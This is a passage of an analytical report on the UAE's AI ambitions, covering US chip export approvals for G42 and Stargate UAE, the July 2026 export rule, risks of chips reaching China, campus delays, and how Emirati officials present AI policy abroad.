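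The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI at a cost of about $30 billion. Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the first 200 megawatts would go live in 2026.

Getting the chips took longer than the announcements suggested. In October 2025 the US approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. G42 responded that its "gold-standard" security would keep chips out of China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

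In November 2025, G42 got approval for chips with the computing power of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. The Commerce Department made the deal conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips G42 could expect each year if its reported share is right. G42 (2025) called the approval a move "from planning to deployment". Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the two presidents unveiled the campus.

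### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports for the US Commerce Department, moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, cites the UAE's support during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoun had approached the White House directly after the war began.

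The new status does not let everyone in the UAE import advanced chips freely. BIS still requires a licence unless the company or agency receiving the chips and everyone who will use them are on an approved list. The effect depends heavily on the buyer:

| Buyer | Until 6 April 2027 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A federal ministry | No licence | No licence |
| Core42 | No licence | Must have become a US company or reapplied for approval |
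| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to view applications favourably | The same |
| A state-owned company in Dubai, such as Moro Hub | Licence needed, with no promise of favourable treatment | The same, unless BIS approves it |

A federal ministry has the simplest case, because the list approves "government agencies of the UAE" with no end date. But the list excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors, as the law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. A ministry therefore can't pass its approval on to the company that runs its servers.

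That could affect the federal agentic AI project. If Core42 bought chips today to run a ministry's agents, both it and the ministry would be on the list. If Core42's approval lapsed in April, the same order would need a licence. The ministry could instead import its own chips or turn to one of the eight American companies on the list, which include FedAI partners Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Amazon (through its cloud business, AWS). Core42 could presumably keep using the chips it already had, since the rule governs exports and transfers.

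The approval of government agencies doesn't cover Moro Hub, but Moro Hub can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

It is unclear whether an emirate's own departments count as agencies "of the UAE". The rule names the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, both federal, as examples, but neither includes nor excludes the emirates. Abu Dhabi's health department may or may not qualify, so a careful exporter would ask BIS first. MBZUAI's status is even less certain, because the rule excludes organisations that receive grants from government agencies.

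Mohammed bin Rashid does not appear in TNW's history of the chip deals, and only one of his ministers does. Thani Al Zeyoudi, the foreign trade minister, told Bloomberg in July that the UAE was ahead of schedule on its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Although foreign affairs are a federal power, Tahnoun could deal with Washington as national security adviser without going through the Prime Minister.

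### Will G42 become American?

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies", a term the rule doesn't define. Morrison Foerster takes it to mean companies with headquarters in the United States. Under the rule's introduction, the two companies must reapply if they fail to become American, but under a note to the list, their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 would therefore be wise to get written confirmation from BIS even if it becomes a U.S. company.

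Reports of a sale have grown more dramatic since the rule came out:

- On 15 July Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors.
- On 3 September Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) cited Bloomberg on exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars.
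- On 4 September Bloomberg reported that executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States.

G42 told Bloomberg that it doesn't comment on confidential discussions, and Bloomberg's sources said that nobody had made a final decision.

American ownership would probably be safer than another temporary permission, and a company planning data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars needs to know it can fill them with chips. But TNW goes too far when it argues that ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that needs no renewal. BIS wrote the list and can rewrite it for American companies too.

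A sale that gave G42 an American majority owner would also raise the number of foreign-owned FedAI partners selling to the federal government from six to ten, out of 17.

Political support in Washington could also weaken before April. Jensen Huang, a leading promoter of the Gulf deals, lost his position as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that the upheaval has helped lawmakers who want to add chip-control bills to the annual defence act. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the G42 deal rests on agreements between governments and should survive, though with less momentum.

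### Could China use the chips?

Someone could ship Abu Dhabi's American chips on to China, or a Chinese company could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi over the internet. Critics of the July rule fear remote rental, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026).

Renting computing power is harder to control through export law. According to the law firm Covington, exporters still need a licence to send the chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. They may also need one if they know that the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. By that account, the rule might not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power for ordinary commercial work. The main protection is the 2025 framework, with its approved cloud providers and customer checks, and it depends on enforcement.

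In February 2026, G42 announced a system for tightly controlling US chips in its data centres, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). That month, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its UAE clusters in breach of export rules.

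The monitoring may have been less advanced than that sounded. After the two governments met on 26 March, the State Department said that G42's secure computing environment was already running, but the company and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture (Bloomberg, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

Some Democrats also question why the Trump administration approved the chips. In *New report reveals how the United Arab Emirates*, the Senate Banking Committee's minority staff point out that investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, four days before the inauguration. Tahnoun backed the investment. According to the report, at least ten later policy decisions benefited the UAE. The timing is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that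 the administration approved the chips in exchange for the investment.

Helberg rejected the suggestion, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway and that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China. Al Zeyoudi has dismissed the fear that chips will reach China through the Gulf. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's Talal Al Kaissi called some commentary on the rule "inaccurate". All three men represent parties to the deals, so a published independent audit would be more convincing.

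### How much of the campus is running?

Probably none of Stargate UAE was running by mid-November 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, The National (2025) reported. By June the expected date was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A 17 November press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), still described the capacity as "supposed to be live this year". Officials have also given higher figures for the first phase, up to 500 megawatts, which would be a tenth of the planned campus.

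The war with Iran has made it less certain that the rest of the campus will be built. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would go ahead with more protection from air attack, but the remaining data centres would probably be spread across the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

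Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Abu Dhabi is mostly flat desert, and Reuters points to the ranges in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah as possible locations. The rulers of those emirates would have to agree.

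## How is the UAE's AI policy presented abroad, and by whom?

Foreign audiences hear two main accounts of the UAE's AI policy. Mohammed bin Rashid and his ministers say their government will be the first to run on AI and that other countries can copy it. Tahnoun bin Zayed, along with the UAE's ambassador in Washington and G42's chief executive, describes the UAE as a safe place for American chips, with AI services to sell to much of the world. President Mohamed bin Zayed, who outranks both groups, leaves most of the public speaking to them.

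| Speaker | Main audience | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammed bin Rashid | Leaders visiting Dubai; the public on X | The UAE will be the first government to use AI on a large scale |
| Omar Al Olama | The United Nations, summits, foreign television | Be optimistic about AI, and don't slow it down |
| Mohamed bin Zayed | Presidents, during state visits | The UAE is a reliable partner |
| Tahnoun bin Zayed | The White House | American chips are safe in the UAE, which will invest in return |
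| Yousef Al Otaiba | Officials and companies in Washington | The UAE has chosen American technology |
| Peng Xiao | Technology companies and possible customers | The UAE can export AI services |

### The claim to be first

Mohammed bin Rashid reaches his largest foreign audience at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Dubai Media Office's *UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid welcome the UAE guests* (2026) reported more than 6,250 attendees that February, including over 500 ministers. In his welcome message, he argued that those who lead change are better placed to shape the future than those who wait for it. Neither he nor the President mentioned AI by name in their messages.

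Mohammad Al Gergawi, who chairs the summit's organisation, called AI one of four forces that are changing what people can do (Dennehy, 2026, *Rise of AI is redefining human capabilities, Mohammed Al Gergawi says*). He also compared worries about new technology with Socrates' warning that writing would weaken memory. "Humanity never regressed because of fear," he said (Khaleej Times, *'New kind of humanity': UAE minister urges governments to rethink roles*).

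Outsiders also praise the UAE at the summit. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, cited a Microsoft study in which 64% of the UAE's working-age population used AI, the highest rate in the world (Georgieva (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries' Preparedness*). The figure supports the claim that Emiratis and foreign residents have taken up AI quickly. But it comes from Microsoft, an investor in G42, and doesn't measure how ministries use AI.

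Mohammed bin Rashid announced the 50% target himself on X in April, writing that "AI is no longer a tool", according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). His English post, reproduced in Inc. Arabia's *The UAE Aims To Become World’s First Government To Run Half Its* (2026), said the UAE would become "the first government globally to operate at this scale through autonomous systems". A month later he called the project "a model that will inspire the world", according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026).

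This claim is about 2028. Al Olama made a more defensible one in Geneva in July, when he said the UAE was the first country to commit to such a target. Foreign coverage was favourable but cautious. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* said the plan "may be" the most ambitious government AI overhaul in the world, and attributed the claim of being first to the UAE.

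Officials use the word "first" so often that it has lost some of its value. In October 2026 the government and the World Economic Forum started an international discussion of principles for government strategy in the age of agentic AI. Aletihad called the UAE the first country in the world to lead such a discussion in its headline, but the category is so narrow that being first in it means little.

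### What the speakers say about risk

Al Olama does most of the talking about risk, and his tone has changed. In October 2023 he warned of a "big catastrophe" if governments took too long to regulate AI, according to The National (2023). In April 2025 he told officials and foreign experts in Dubai that the UAE would focus on speeding up AI and stay out of the debate over regulation versus innovation (Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*).

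The UAE's AI minister was even more cautious in Geneva on 6 July 2026, when he represented Mohamed bin Zayed at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* reports that he warned AI could become "tyrannical" if a few companies or countries controlled it, and called for independent judicial mechanisms to oversee it across borders. In *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*, Combs (2026) emphasised his call to prioritise access to technology and infrastructure.

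The state news agency's version of the speech, in Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026), contains neither the warning nor the judicial mechanisms. In it, Al Olama asks governments to shift their attention from regulation to AI's "impact and outcomes". Both accounts could be right, since courts could punish harm after it happens without anyone restricting AI beforehand. But a foreign delegate who heard the speech would have come away with a rather different idea of how much control Al Olama wants than an Emirati who read about it.

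He was clearer in an October interview with the American channel CNBC, saying that the UAE would not "press the brakes" on AI or ask companies to stop, and that the global debate had become dangerously pessimistic. Asked about recent leaks and breaches involving AI labs, he said people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do, Al Bayan reported. He accepted that there were risks but thought doomsday scenarios were unlikely.

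The UN's own scientific panel was far more worried. In June it had warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", whether or not anyone misused it, according to UN Geneva's *AI Governance* (2026). Al Olama responded to concerns about loss of control by saying that the UAE's rules are proactive without being restrictive and keep the technology in check. That is hard to accept as it stands, because the companies that train the most powerful models are mostly American, and Emirati rules don't govern what happens in their laboratories.

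Al Olama told CNBC that calling those companies "labs" makes them sound like non-profits working for the public good, when they are businesses that should answer for what they do. He didn't explain how the UAE would hold them to account. This is a practical question because OpenAI will be the main user of Abu Dhabi's first large AI cluster.

Mohammed bin Rashid has said very little about AI risk. In one of his few uses of the word, he wrote in May 2025 that schoolchildren should learn about AI's ethics and "risks" as well as its algorithms and uses (Gulf Today (2025)). At the 2026 summit he called cybersecurity "the primary line of defence", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid visits the media centre* (2026). Otherwise he offers general assurances, such as "People come first" in April and "Technology must serve people" in May.

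In his main statements on the agentic AI project in April, May and September 2026, Mohammed bin Rashid does not discuss loss of control, criminal misuse or what happens when an agent makes a wrong decision. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, he says that the government "has chosen to lead the shift" and that its ambitions are "boundless".

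He promises to train federal employees and says he wants "to fully engage them in this transformation", according to Dubai Media Office. He doesn't address whether the government will still need all of them if each does the work of ten. Al Olama warned at the May retreat that governments that adopt agentic AI late risk falling further and further behind, but his warning wasn't about workers.

### The 2024 position on AI

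Misuse gets more attention in the cabinet's formal statement of its international position, which dates from September 2024. The AI minister's office wrote it with the office of Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology. The UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) sets out six principles, whose initials spell ACCESS:

- **Advancement:** develop Emirati AI tools and invest in research and data centres
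- **Collaboration:** share research, expertise and standards with other countries
- **Community:** give all parts of society access to AI
- **Ethics:** make AI fair, accountable and understandable, and protect privacy
- **Sustainability:** apply AI to environmental problems and help set standards for its own energy use
- **Safety:** protect digital infrastructure and help write international security standards

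The UAE also makes five foreign-policy commitments on AI. It will take part in the forums that shape AI standards, support international alliances on AI, and use joint research to promote peace. It wants "checkpoints within AI tools" that would let governments see whether developers are meeting ethical standards, and international rules to hold countries responsible for harmful AI.

The wording of that last commitment varies. The policy would make countries responsible for AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations", whereas the version in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024) covers tools that "could cause harm or destabilization". The ministry's version would include accidents as well as attacks, so a country could be responsible for a system that its developers lost control of. The policy's narrower text is presumably the authoritative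 one.

Much of the UAE's international AI policy has more to do with economic growth and national prestige than with preventing misuse, which Cabral (2024) took as its main purpose in *UAE's new international AI policy aims to prevent misuse of technology*. The UAE Government's official summary, *The UAE’s International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*, lists strengthening the country's position "as a global leader" among the objectives. The safety principle deals mostly with cybersecurity and doesn't discuss loss of control.

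The policy lists G42, MGX, the Technology Innovation Institute and AI71, all from Abu Dhabi, and the Dubai Future Foundation as proof of the UAE's strength. It also presents the open release of Falcon as the country's gift to AI developers everywhere. Mohammed bin Rashid's cabinet was therefore promoting Abu Dhabi institutions that he doesn't control.

### Partnerships and a school curriculum

Since June 2026 Al Olama has also had an agency, the Federal Authority for AI and Data. It is responsible for international coordination and partnerships on AI, data and digital government, according to Al Bayan, so a foreign ministry that wanted to copy the UAE's digital services would probably start there. Other federal officials also represent the country on AI. Thani Al Zeyoudi, the trade minister, did so when the UN launched its Global Dialogue (Al Jundi's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive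 AI governance*), and negotiations over chips have gone through Tahnoun.

The cabinet's most concrete offer to other governments is the UAE's school AI curriculum, which runs from kindergarten to the end of secondary school and began in government schools in 2025. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved a way to provide it to education ministries in every country. Mohammed bin Rashid said in Al Bayan that this was "so that everyone benefits from the Emirati experience", but he named no country that had asked for the curriculum.

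This too depends on Abu Dhabi. The Education Ministry has developed the curriculum with G42's Presight, AI71 and MBZUAI, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE moves to embed AI learning across entire school system*. The curriculum covers about 300,000 pupils, so the UAE has something to show foreign ministers. Lesson plans are also easier to share than computing power because they need no American export licence.

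### The message to Washington

Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba stated Abu Dhabi's message most clearly on 8 May 2026, at a technology exhibition in Washington. "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging," he said (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). He compared the choice with the UAE's departure from OPEC, the oil producers' group, after nearly sixty years. He said the country's "new club" would be built on AI and trusted partnerships. It includes Pax Silica, a framework through which the United States and its partners cooperate on AI, critical minerals and supply chains.

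Al Otaiba spoke fifteen days after Mohammed bin Rashid announced the agentic AI project. He mentioned the appointment of the first AI minister and the founding of MBZUAI, but not the project. His listeners cared about whether American chips would be secure in Abu Dhabi, which has little to do with the speed of Emirati public services.

He also said that American technology in Abu Dhabi could serve "roughly half the world's population". Peng Xiao gives a similar figure of four billion people, which EconoTimes describes as potential reach, not a count of customers. The estimate seems to be based on proximity, since nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, according to Middle East AI News. Many of those people can already use AI from data centres elsewhere. EconoTimes also found that the government had no official target for replacing energy exports with AI, so the export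 plan is still more Peng Xiao's ambition than national policy.

Mohamed bin Zayed supports this message by appearing beside American presidents. Middle East AI News' *UAE sets a global policy for AI* says his 2024 meeting with Joe Biden "removed all doubt" that AI was at the top of the UAE's agenda. In 2025 he stood with Donald Trump at the unveiling of the AI campus. These visits show other governments that he can commit the country to a deal of that size.

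### Is there one national strategy?

Emirati media usually present all this as a single effort. On 2 December 2026, the country's national day, Aletihad described the federal reforms, staff training and new language models together as national progress. The two rulers encourage this by giving each other credit. Middle East Online's *UAE president* quotes Mohamed bin Zayed praising "my brother Mohammed Bin Rashid" for making the Dubai summit important.

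Some outside commentators also see coordination. Middle East AI News interpreted the 2024 position as a way to help a growing number of Emirati leaders pursue one AI agenda abroad "in a well-coordinated fashion". Two government offices drafted the position jointly, which supports that interpretation, as does the fact that Al Otaiba and the Prime Minister both call the UAE a model for other countries and talk about trust.

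Mohammed bin Rashid and Al Otaiba mean different things by trust. In September Mohammed bin Rashid called it "the currency we are betting on" and traced it to the UAE's laws, infrastructure and reputation. Al Otaiba was discussing whether Washington could trust the UAE with US chips, and he gave "active oversight by both governments" as the reason it should.

The messages differ most on how close the UAE is to the United States. In June 2026, a month after Al Otaiba ruled out hedging, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with a statement on AI by the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. This was routine for a member of the bloc and unrelated to buying Chinese equipment. Still, the UAE wants to be a partner to everyone at the UN and an American ally in Washington, and a serious dispute between the United States and China over AI rules would make that harder. Al Olama's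 fear of a few countries controlling AI is also in tension with a campus that depends on chips from one country.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a deliberate strategy to present the UAE as both a centre of innovation and a leader in responsible AI. It cites the country's data rules and its ban on social media for children under 15. Those policies are real, but a foreign government can learn little from them about how safely the UAE will run AI agents.

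The evidence of rivalry between the emirates is weaker and mostly concerns business. At Abu Dhabi's research council on 12 October, Hamdan bin Mohammed spoke about what "the UAE" was building, according to Al Bayan's headline. Two weeks later he opened Dubai's AI festival, said he wanted "Dubai" at the heart of the changes AI was bringing, and set a target of attracting more than 1,000 specialised companies by 2030, Al Bayan reported. Abu Dhabi wants such companies too, but the two cities can compete for them, as they do in banking and tourism, and still agree on foreign policy.

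Sovereignty is a bigger problem for the national image. The cabinet promises to keep most of its AI agents on secure government infrastructure, and open models such as Falcon give the country some independence from foreign suppliers. Middle East AI News says the July 2026 export rule confirms that Washington now considers computing in the UAE "core to US AI strategy". Al Otaiba can present that as a success, but it is more awkward for a minister promising sovereign AI, because the government can control its data and software and still need American permission for the next generation of chips.
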